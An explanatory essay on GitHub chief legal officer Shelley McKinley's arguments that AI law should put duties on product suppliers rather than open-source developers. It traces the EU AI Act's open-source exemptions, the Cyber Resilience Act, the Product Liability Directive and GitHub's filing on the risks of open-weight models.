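# Shelley McKinley and GitHub on AI regulation and open-source developers

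## Who is Shelley McKinley, and what was at stake for open-source developers?

Shelley McKinley is a technology lawyer who became chief legal officer of GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing software code, in 2021. She argues that AI law should place duties on those who supply AI products, not on the people who write and share the components inside them. She makes this case most fully in a Fortune op-ed, *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* (2023), published as the European Union entered the last negotiations on its AI Act. She wrote that compliance is "appropriately the responsibility of entities that incorporate open source components" in AI applications.

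Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Much of AI is built with open-source software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, free toolkits that developers use to train models. A law on AI therefore has to specify who, from the author of a free tool to the seller of a finished product, must do the paperwork and testing.

### Career

McKinley was legal counsel at the games publisher Wizards of the Coast before she joined Microsoft. According to GitHub's *Our leadership* page, she started there in 2005, providing legal support for parts of the Developer Division, which makes tools for programmers. She later worked on the Xbox games console and the HoloLens headset, and led legal, corporate and external affairs teams across Europe. Her last post before GitHub was head of Microsoft's Technology and Corporate Responsibility group. OpenForum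 Europe's speaker biography, *Shelley McKinley*, lists sustainability, accessibility, justice reform, human rights and responsible AI among the group's programmes. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for internal rules and reviews meant to keep AI systems fair and safe.

That background shows in the op-ed, where McKinley does not oppose regulation but disputes who should carry the duties it imposes. She accepts that AI systems can do real harm, such as biased decisions about people's life opportunities and the spread of misinformation.

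At GitHub she has led the teams for legal work, developer policy, social impact, and trust and safety, which handles abuse on the platform. Tech Brew's *How big new AI regulatory pushes could affect open source* (2024), an interview with her, describes how she lobbies lawmakers on behalf of open-source developers. She also advises on products. Women's Forum's *Shelley McKinley*, another conference biography, credits her with a "central role" in bringing generative AI to the world through Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Such biographies tend to flatter, but the timing fits, since she joined GitHub in the year it first previewed Copilot. In Lessons I Learned in Law's *Eat Your Own Dog Food*, a podcast episode from about June 2025, she discusses advising on a technology before the law had caught up with it.

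GitHub listed McKinley as chief legal officer in autumn 2025, but it is unclear whether she still holds the post in late 2026. An unofficial copy of GitHub's *Our leadership* page, stored in April 2026, omits her and includes Dave Green, an associate general counsel. That copy is weak evidence that she has left, and GitHub does not appear to have announced her departure.

### GitHub's two interests

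GitHub is a website built around Git, a free program that records every change to a set of files. Each project is stored in a repository, a folder that includes the project's full history, and anyone can read a public repository. GitHub says more than 150 million developers use the site, and Tech Brew reports that it hosts tens of millions of open-source projects.

GitHub's first interest in AI law comes from this hosting business, which benefits when people can publish code and models without first hiring a lawyer. The second comes from Copilot, which GitHub sells by subscription. As Copilot's supplier, GitHub is one of the companies that would bear the duties McKinley proposes, so she is not simply asking lawmakers to spare her employer. Her rule would still serve GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, which uses free components in its products on an enormous scale and gains when volunteers keep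 writing them. Copilot's models were also trained on public code, and some of the developers who wrote that code dispute this use.

GitHub's place inside Microsoft has changed since McKinley wrote her op-ed. When Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018, the two firms promised that it would "operate independently and remain an open platform" (The Stack, *Why Microsoft's decision to bury GitHub in its CoreAI group*). In August 2025 GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced that he would leave. TechRadar's *GitHub CEO resigns* reported that Microsoft would not appoint a successor and that GitHub would report more directly into CoreAI, Microsoft's division for AI platforms and tools. The change was limited, since Dohmke already reported to CoreAI's head, Jay Parikh, through another executive (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft had made CoreAI responsible for building out Copilot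 when it announced the division, according to CRN's *Microsoft Moves GitHub Into CoreAI Group, CEO Confirms Upcoming Departure*.

The arrangement has held. In October 2026, Parikh (2026) set out the company's plans under his own name in *GitHub Universe 2026*. That same month, Dohmke's new firm Entire launched a rival platform, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke's startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*. McKinley's 2023 statements date from when GitHub had its own chief executive, but its policy staff now work under the executive who runs Microsoft's AI tools business. That is a reason to watch whether GitHub's interests as a host remain as influential.

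### From a volunteer's library to a company's product

Suppose a volunteer writes a library (code that other programs can use) that extracts text from PDF files. She puts it in a public repository under an open-source licence. Strangers report bugs and send in fixes, and she decides which fixes to accept. Anyone who dislikes her choices can copy the project and develop their own version.

A company that makes recruitment software needs to read CVs. One of its engineers adds the library to the program, usually with a single line in a file that lists the outside code the program needs. The program then uses the volunteer's code to read every CV that arrives as a PDF. The company adds an AI model that scores the applicants and sells the result to employers.

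The volunteer is the upstream developer, and the company is the downstream provider. They have no contract, and no money changes hands. She may never learn that the company exists. If she does and objects, she can't withdraw its permission to use the library, because open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, as GitHub explains in a post on a California AI bill. Most also disclaim any warranty, though how far that disclaimer is legally enforceable is a separate question.

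McKinley's rule is persuasive because of this gap in knowledge. Judging whether the recruitment software treats applicants fairly requires knowing what jobs are on offer, what data the company used, where it set the cut-off score and whether a person looks at the rejections. The company can find this out but the volunteer can't, so if a law required her to write a risk assessment, she would either guess or delete her repository.

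The idea of open source is harder to apply to AI models than to ordinary software. Programmers write source code as text that other programmers can read, understand and change. AI developers instead create a model by running a training program over a large body of data. The program adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A person can learn very little about what the model will do by reading its weights. People usually change a model's behaviour by training it further on new examples. To rebuild it from scratch, they would need the training code, the data and a lot of computing power.

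Openness in AI therefore comes in degrees. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of its licence or whether its code and data are public. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was working on a definition for AI in 2024, and McKinley told Tech Brew that it was "headed in the right direction". She liked that it pushed for transparency without the pitfalls of requiring developers to publish whole datasets. Without those datasets, however, outsiders cannot fully check what a model learned from, or reproduce it. She also said that people tend to choose whichever definition suits what they are promoting at the time, and companies that host or sell AI have as much reason to do so as anyone.

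Models are also closer than libraries to a finished product. The PDF library can't be used for hiring until somebody builds hiring software around it, but a capable language model will rank a pile of CVs if a user asks it to. In this debate, both count as AI components, as do datasets and training code, yet a downstream provider may have almost nothing left to build around the model. McKinley's division between component and product, which is easy to apply to the library, is therefore harder to apply to the model.

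### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases its obligations mainly on what an AI system is for. Most software, such as a spam filter, is subject to almost no new obligations. The Act sets special rules for certain practices and uses, and separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

| Category | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work, with narrow exceptions | Bans them |
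| High-risk systems | AI used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure | Requires risk management, sound data, documentation and human oversight before sale or use |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | Requires suppliers or users to tell people that they are dealing with AI or seeing its output |
| General-purpose AI models | Large language models | Requires documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content, with extra duties for the most capable models |

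The extra duties in the last row apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. They include safety testing and reporting serious incidents.

The recruitment software in the example is a high-risk system, so the company that sells it must meet the full list of requirements. A coding assistant such as Copilot is not on the high-risk list. GitHub therefore takes on fairly light duties for Copilot when it agrees that product suppliers should comply, at least as long as customers use it only to write code.

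The word "provider" worried open-source developers. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Under its draft, anyone who put an AI system on the market under their own name was a provider, "whether for payment or free of charge". Elsewhere the draft tied the market to commercial activity, but it did not say whether posting a working system in a public repository was commercial. A student who shared a CV-ranking program could not be sure that the law didn't apply to them. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) dates the start of the company's work on the Act to 2021.

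The Council, where the member states' governments sit, settled its position in December 2022. McKinley points out that ChatGPT had come out a week earlier. The European Parliament spent the following months deciding how to respond to it. The text that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 included an exemption for open-source developers, which she welcomed. She had doubts about its new rules for foundation models, Parliament's term for the large models behind systems like ChatGPT. The rules looked to her like obligations "tailored for products", and she could not see how open-source developers, academics and non-profits could comply with them.

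Her op-ed came out a month after that vote, in time for the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a final text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide from the Linux Foundation's European arm, the rules phase in until 2 August 2027, and the final law kept some exemptions for open source.

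Developers outside Europe also had reason to care about the Act, because open-source projects have contributors and users in many countries, and a rule that binds some of them can affect the whole project. McKinley also expected other governments to copy the Act, as many had copied the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. She told Tech Brew in 2024 that the EU's regulatory effort would probably remain the leading one for the foreseeable future, and that she did not necessarily expect a comprehensive federal AI law in the United States within the next year.

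### McKinley's words and GitHub's

McKinley wrote the Fortune op-ed and a post in GitHub's Copilot Trust Center that defends the product, and she gave the interviews. Even in these sources, her views are not entirely separate from GitHub's, because she signed the op-ed as chief legal officer and in places writes "we", as a company does.

Most of GitHub's detailed policy work is credited to people other than McKinley. GitHub published a paper on the AI Act with several other organisations in July 2023, and Peter Cihon, of the company's policy staff, explained it in Tech Brew (2023). Dohmke gave the speech in Brussels that asked policymakers for an exemption. Margaret Tucker wrote the company's September policy update, *Developer policy update* (2026), and the letter on the California bill comes from a coalition that GitHub joined with Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla. McKinley led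 the department that handles developer policy for at least part of this period, so she probably agreed with most of what it produced in those years. That does not make her its author, and GitHub's documents cover several points, including the wording of the exemption, in far more detail than anything she has published herself.

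## What did McKinley and GitHub ask of the EU AI Act, and what did they get?

In July 2023, McKinley asked EU lawmakers to keep Parliament's exemption for open-source developers and to adjust its rules for foundation models so that people without a company behind them could comply. The final Act granted much of both requests. It exempts most open models from the heaviest paperwork, and on one point it is less strict than what GitHub had offered to accept. But the exemption has many conditions and does not cover the most capable models.

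### The op-ed and the Brussels speech

McKinley first accepted that AI systems should meet legal requirements before anyone sells or deploys them. She then argued that some of the tools the Act would rely on had been "pioneered in the open-source community". Her examples were model cards, which record how a developer built and tested a model and what it is for, and datasheets, which record where a dataset came from and why someone collected it. This gives the community a little too much credit, since a paper GitHub co-signed nine days later traces both tools to academic scholarship and says the sharing platforms followed.

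She then listed what open models had contributed. Developers had made useful models small enough to run on a phone and had supported neglected languages, and academics could study how the models worked inside. For these reasons she wanted the final law to adopt Parliament's exemption, which encouraged open-source developers to document their work but did not require them to. She asked negotiators to match the duties for foundation models to each model's level of risk and to make sure developers could carry them out. She proposed no wording and did not mention that Parliament's exemption did not cover foundation models.

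Dohmke had asked for more in a speech in Brussels on 3 February 2023, months before Parliament adopted its position. GitHub published the text as *Europe’s chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023). He said that "open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act" because they are often volunteers, many with two jobs, who have no compliance department. He wanted the burden to fall on "entities shipping products". McKinley held the same principle but qualified it. GitHub later wrote that the speech built on its recommendations for "a tailored exemption", so the company's request was narrower than its chief executive made it sound.

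Dohmke's main example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that researchers in Munich released in August 2022 with the support of a non-profit, an open-source collaborative and two companies. Training it cost more than €500,000. Outside developers then made it efficient enough to run on a smartphone. The example shows what open release can do, but the model's makers were not unfunded volunteers.

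### The joint paper

On 26 July 2023 GitHub and five other organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which turned these general requests into amendments. The co-signatories were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models much as GitHub hosts code; Creative Commons, which provides free licences for text and images; EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models; LAION, a non-profit that releases datasets; and the think tank Open Future.

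They made five recommendations:

1. Define "AI component", a term that Parliament had used without explaining.
2. State clearly that developing open-source components together, and posting them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Set up an AI Office that coordinates regulators and consults open-source developers.
4. Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions, including through public demos.
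5. Make the duties for foundation models proportionate to how people develop and use them.

Parliament's draft already partly met the second request. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, exempted open-source components that nobody supplied commercially. Under them, hosting a component in an open repository did not count as placing it on the market, and its developers had no duty to help companies that used it. But the last sentence of Article 2(5e) undid much of this by excluding foundation models from the exemption. By the coalition's count, several hundred open models met Parliament's definition of a foundation model.

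Those models would have fallen under Article 28b, to which the coalition had four practical objections. The biggest concerned quality management. A quality management system usually assumes a final product, which sets the standard to aim for, and staff who know the law, but a typical volunteer project has neither. The draft also called for independent experts, which a regulator might read as a duty to hire outside auditors. It required developers to log the energy they used, although many open projects train on borrowed computers whose consumption only the owner can measure. Finally, developers would have had to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had existed for nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal entity, so it was unclear who would have held the files.

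The objections about energy logs and ten-year files are hard to answer because some developers could not meet those requirements however much they spent. The argument against auditors is weaker. The coalition pointed out that outside experts can already examine an open model, but a competent one may not have done so.

The coalition accepted baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment for all foundation models, including open ones, that developers put into service or made available on the market. It wanted only the heavier duties to depend on commercial deployment or on a threshold set by the AI Office. It listed the paragraph on independent experts among both the duties it accepted and those it considered impractical, most likely because it accepted the paragraph's risk assessment requirement and opposed only compulsory outside audits.

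Paul Keller wrote in Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a post announcing the paper, that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption". In Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*, GitHub's Peter Cihon singled out as "controversial" the demand that a developer control the whole chain of development. In open projects, one group may gather the data, another train the model and a third own the computers.

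### What the final Act granted

| Request in the joint paper | Result |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Not granted; the main duties attach to AI systems and general-purpose AI models |
| No duties for sharing components in public repositories | Mostly granted for tools and other components, but not for general-purpose models |
| An AI Office | Granted; it supervises general-purpose models |
| Limited real-world testing | Partly granted; providers may test high-risk systems under a formal testing plan |
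| Proportionate duties for foundation models | Granted, with a lighter regime for open models and extra duties at systemic risk |

Article 2(12) exempts finished AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. These exceptions cover nearly every system on which the Act imposes real duties, so the systems that remain exempt, such as an open-source spam filter, would have faced few duties anyway.

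Article 25(4) helps McKinley's upstream developer more. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help it needs to comply, but exempts people who offer tools or components to the public under an open-source licence. The volunteer whose PDF library ends up in recruitment software therefore has no obligation to the recruitment company under this rule.

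That protection does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule could require a volunteer group to sign an agreement with every recruitment company that builds on its model, even companies it has never heard of. A court might decide that someone who posts a free download does not "supply" anyone, but the article leaves this open.

Besides the copyright policy and the training summary, Article 53 requires model providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build on the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the open-source exception removes the last two duties. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information.

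The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The policy must cover how the developer identifies and respects rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on general-purpose models that both duties apply because publishing weights does not necessarily reveal what data went into the model or whether its developer respected copyright.

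The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to exclude it.

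The final Act gave GitHub more than it had asked for on two points. In the joint paper, GitHub and its partners had accepted technical documentation and risk assessment as baseline duties for every foundation model on the market. The Act exempts open models below the level of systemic risk from the documentation duty, and Article 53 contains no general duty to assess risk.

### One model under two laws

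Suppose a dozen volunteers in several countries train a language model using computing time donated by a university. They post the weights, code and a model card in a public repository under an open-source licence. They haven't formed a legal entity and charge nothing.

The recitals in Parliament's draft would have helped the group, because posting a component in an open repository did not count as placing it on the market. But the group's model is a foundation model, so Article 2(5e) appeared to exclude it from the exemption. The group would then have needed a quality management system, energy records from the university, someone to keep the files for ten years and perhaps paid auditors. A group like this might well have decided not to publish.

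Under the final law, they must first work out whether they have a general-purpose model, which the European Commission presumes only above roughly 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. If they do, the next question is whether they have placed it on the market. The Act defines this as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so an unpaid group with no business behind it has a good argument that the duties do not apply. But the Commission also lists a model's first upload to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. It says such examples need case-by-case assessment, which leaves a dozen people without a lawyer unsure whether the duties apply to them.

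If the Act applies to a model made by a collaborative, the Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the collaborative itself. The provider needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but it doesn't need technical documentation for the authorities or, if it is based outside the EU, a representative there. These requirements are much lighter than those in Parliament's draft, and volunteers could plausibly meet them if they kept track of their data from the start.

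A company that adapts the model takes on a provider's duties for it only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the adaptation used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Most companies that fine-tune a model for their own use will stay below that, but they remain responsible for any AI system they build with it.

GitHub fared better than its users. In the Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to a repository that someone else hosts is the model's provider. A platform that only stores the file does not take on the provider's duties.

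### Licences, money and enforcement

The July 2025 guidelines also settle much of what counts as open source for general-purpose models. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with more than a set number of users to obtain a separate licence. It may require credit and the same terms for adapted versions. The Commission also allows proportionate, non-discriminatory restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. This departs from the usual rule that open-source software is free to use for any purpose. It matters for models such as BLOOM, which the joint paper showcases and which its developers released under a "Responsible AI License" that restricts certain uses.

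Charging money can also end the exemption. A developer loses it by selling commercial licences alongside a free academic one, by making users buy support before they can get the model, or by offering the model only on its own site behind a fee or next to paid advertising. The Commission also treats collecting personal data as payment, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. A company can still give away a model and sell optional support or premium versions with extra tools, as long as the basic model remains free and usable.

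A provider can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for general-purpose models. Providers that don't follow it must show compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to withdraw one from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling for a group with no turnover is €15 million. That figure alone could worry a dozen volunteers, although a regulator is unlikely to seek that much from them over a missing training summary.

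Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 by adopting the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It did not change Articles 2(12) and 53(2). It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay gives the recruitment company more time and also postpones the problem of written agreements in Article 25(4). The Omnibus kept the open-source carve-out in that article but added breaches of the article to the offences that can lead to fines.

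A new ban matters more to people who release image generators. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited placing on the market AI systems intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification. An open-source licence does not exempt a system, because Article 2(12) does not cover banned practices. Under the Omnibus, however, the corrections a provider can reasonably be expected to make depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. That is sensible, since a developer can't fix copies that other people have already downloaded.

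### Too narrow, or too easy to claim?

In September 2024 Tech Brew asked McKinley whether the Act had done enough for open-source AI. She said this "still remains to be seen". She was pleased that the Act addressed the subject, but officials had yet to write much of the detail, and she wanted to be sure developers could implement it. Much of that detail now exists, and it has drawn criticism from two sides.

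Some commentators find the exemption too narrow. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exemption for AI systems "surprisingly limited" and says the Act often applies to open-source projects. inno3's *Open Source et IA* finds that the Act's wording reflects a narrow idea of what open source means in AI. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, concludes that the Act discourages people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. Hartnett (2024), in *Thought Leadership*, called the treatment of open-source licences an area of "confusion and concern".

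Osborne is more favourable, arguing that the Act recognises the value of open source but that its exemptions are "not blank cheques". McKinley's own principle supports that reply on finished systems. She had endorsed an exemption based on risk, and a program that unfairly rejects job applicants does the same harm whether its code is secret or public. The complaint about complexity is harder to dismiss, especially for developers who, unlike companies, may not be able to pay someone to read the rules. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide for developers, has to draw on the Act, the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines to explain which models are fully or partially exempt.

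Other critics think the exemption is too easy to claim. The researchers Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse argue that it rewards models that are open in name only, whose makers publish the weights but little about how they trained them. Kazeeva shares part of this concern and warns that the Act's lack of a precise definition encourages "openish" systems.

The guidelines address part of the criticism, because a company can no longer count on the exemption if its licence bars commercial use or large competitors. But they are only the Commission's reading of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how to interpret it. The more serious problem remains that a company can meet every condition without releasing its training data or training code, and still be exempt from telling the authorities how it trained the model or how the model performed in tests. Inspecting a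 finished AI system does not reveal how its developers trained it, a point made in the joint paper.

The training summary narrows the gap and fits McKinley's preference for transparency without fully public datasets. But it does not include test results, which a large company that releases open weights can easily afford to document. Lawmakers could restore the documentation duty for commercial releases while still exempting volunteers, which would be close to what GitHub and its partners proposed in 2023.

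## Who should answer for harm done with freely shared code and models?

The AI Act mostly sets out what a developer must do before releasing a system or model. Civil liability separately determines who pays when someone gets hurt, and a company can owe compensation even if it has met every regulatory duty. The warranty disclaimer in an open-source licence is an agreement only between the person who shares the code and the person who takes it. A third party injured by the code never agreed to it.

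The debate often conflates licence disclaimers, liability for damages and regulatory compliance. McKinley's op-ed said that companies should answer for the open-source components in their AI applications, but she was writing about compliance and made no claim about damages. Peter Cihon went further in an interview the same year. He said that licences disclaiming warranty and liability had enabled individuals to contribute, that a company takes on the liability when it builds open source into a product, and that AI should follow the same approach. His argument moves from a licence clause to lawsuits to regulation, and each step needs its own justification.

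### GitHub's argument

The volunteer who wrote the PDF library gave it away, and the law often holds givers to a lower standard than sellers. In Germany, for instance, a giver is generally liable only for intent and gross negligence. This is a good reason to bar the recruitment company from suing her, but a weaker reason to bar a job applicant, who received no gift.

Cihon also argued that downstream providers have the resources to comply, and that contributors would stop if the law treated them like companies. The first argument holds when a large software firm uses a hobbyist's code, but it fails when a three-person start-up builds on a model released by one of the richest companies in the world. The second is plausible, since a volunteer has little reason to risk a lawsuit over a project, though Cihon offered no figures. The better argument is still that only the company using the code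 knows how it is used.

GitHub applied the same reasoning to security law in 2023. The draft Cyber Resilience Act would require companies that sell digital products to keep them secure and fix vulnerabilities. It exempted non-commercial open source, but GitHub's *Partnering with EU policymakers to ensure the Cyber Resilience Act works* pointed out that it is hard to tell what counts as non-commercial when non-profits sell technical support and developers accept sponsorships and grants. GitHub wanted to exempt all open-source software not offered as a paid or monetised product. It also feared that the law might treat code-hosting platforms, including its own, as distributors.

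### What EU law now provides

GitHub got most of this. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) notes that the final Cyber Resilience Act largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that support projects that companies rely on. The Act's recitals add that hosting software on a collaboration platform does not by itself count as supplying it.

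Manufacturers must check the components they use and report any vulnerability they find to the maintainer, so the checking falls to the company rather than the volunteer. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and submit a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

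Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, a manufacturer must pay compensation for damage that a defective product causes, even if it was not careless. Under Recital 13, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software given away for free can still be covered, because supplying it in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, as IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, points out.

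The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date a day earlier. Products already on the market stay under the old rules. Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until Austria passes the law, an injured person there generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company.

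### A free model in a medical app

Suppose volunteers train a model to predict blood sugar from sensor readings. They post the weights under an open-source licence, with a model card stating that all their data came from adults. A company builds the model into a paid app that recommends insulin doses, and launches it in the EU in 2027 without testing it on children. The app recommends far too much insulin for a nine-year-old, who suffers brain damage.

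The regulatory duties fall on the company. EU medical device law requires it to show that the app is safe before selling it, and the AI Act will later add more duties. Neither law requires the volunteers to test the company's app.

The child's family can claim compensation from the company. They must prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, which helps when the fault lies in millions of numbers that nobody can read. The company can't avoid liability by blaming a free component. According to the reference site Cyber Laws, liability applies once a company integrates open-source software into a commercial product. If the company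 is based outside the EU, the family can claim against its importer or its representative in the EU.

The licence matters only if the company later tries to recover its money from the volunteers. The disclaimer makes that difficult, and so does the model card, where the company could read that the data came from adults. But the disclaimer gives the company no defence against the child, because the directive does not let a manufacturer use a contract term to limit what it owes an injured person.

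The answer changes with how people released and used the model:

| Who released the model | How it reached the patient | Whom the family can sue under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid volunteers | In a company's app | The company |
| A business, as part of its commercial activity | In another company's app | Both, if the model itself was defective |
| Unpaid volunteers | A parent downloaded it and ran it at home | Nobody |

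For the middle row, it is unsettled whether a model's weights count as a product. The directive does not treat information, including "mere source code", as a product, but weights are neither source code nor an ordinary program. In a 2024 filing, GitHub itself compared weights to a compiled software library, which suggests that they are software and therefore a product.

The directive also leaves out some of the harms McKinley named in her op-ed. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so an applicant whom the recruitment software unfairly rejects must rely on national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a provider's fault had led to the AI's output. The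 Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

Some politicians want the withdrawn liability rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal. By then, incidents with AI agents had intensified the dispute over who is responsible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen are split on the issue. Open-source developers have reason to follow this debate because a fault-based claim need not depend on whether the defendant was selling anything.

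### Models that nobody can recall

McKinley's rule works only if there is a company between the developer and the victim. If a man downloads an image generator and makes fake nudes of a colleague, she has no supplier to sue. An AI expert quoted in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (Morrison, 2023) thought open source was incompatible with safe deployment because there is no easy way to take responsibility for misuse.

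GitHub (2024) gave its fullest answer in a 27 March 2024 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. The NTIA had asked whether the government should restrict models with widely available weights. Mike Linksvayer, GitHub's vice president of developer policy, and Cihon signed the filing.

They divided misuse into reckless and malicious. Reckless use means relying on an untrustworthy system, as the insulin company did. They saw no marginal risk of this from open weights, meaning no harm beyond what closed models already make possible. They saw perhaps a benefit, since good documentation helps a company choose a suitable model. Malicious use covers fraud, hacking, harassment and weapons design, and they conceded that open weights add some risk of it. Closed services often filter requests and monitor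 users, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out both safeguards.

The risk from a freely shared model depends on who uses it. Linksvayer and Cihon argued that states can train powerful models themselves, but individuals and smaller groups often can't, so a free model may give them new capabilities. They wanted regulators to examine each harm separately and consider every step needed to cause it. Someone who learns from a model how to make a weapon must still obtain the materials and build it, while a hacker faces no such physical barrier.

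They therefore mainly recommended regulating AI systems rather than models. The danger depends on what developers connect a model to, what filters they add and what the user wants. They also wanted governments to build "societal resilience", which means preparing people and institutions to withstand misuse instead of trying to keep the technology scarce. They cited software security as a precedent, since many researchers there look for flaws and maintainers publish fixes.

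GitHub concluded that the evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions", but it did not rule out limits on models altogether. Linksvayer and Cihon wrote that "once released, a model cannot be fully recalled". They suggested that developers consider staged release for new, possibly paradigm-shifting kinds of model, for example by offering access through a service before publishing the weights. They also asked the government to say what level of performance might weigh against open release.

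NTIA largely agreed in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

GitHub's reading of the evidence on image generators was already generous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes how people exploited open-source models to produce fake nudes cheaply and easily, including nudes of schoolchildren. "Nudification" sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, though that figure does not separate sites using open models from the rest. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to depict particular people, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded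 these variants almost 15 million times. GitHub had sensibly singled out deepfake apps for close scrutiny, but many of these users did not need an app.

The evidence on language models is more mixed. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and improved only slightly on existing open models in biology. GitHub had asked for this kind of marginal-risk test, and the results supported release. But if developers compare each release with the one before, each increase in risk can look small even as the total grows.

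In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. That October, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the lag has stayed anywhere near that, open models have since passed the level of Claude Opus 4, and their users can remove any built-in safeguards. This is evidence of capability rather than of attacks, but it makes GitHub's 2024 conclusion a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

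Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse either. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The case also weakens GitHub's point about states, since these hackers used an American company's model even though China trains powerful models of its own. Anthropic noticed the attacks and banned the accounts, which it could not have done if the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

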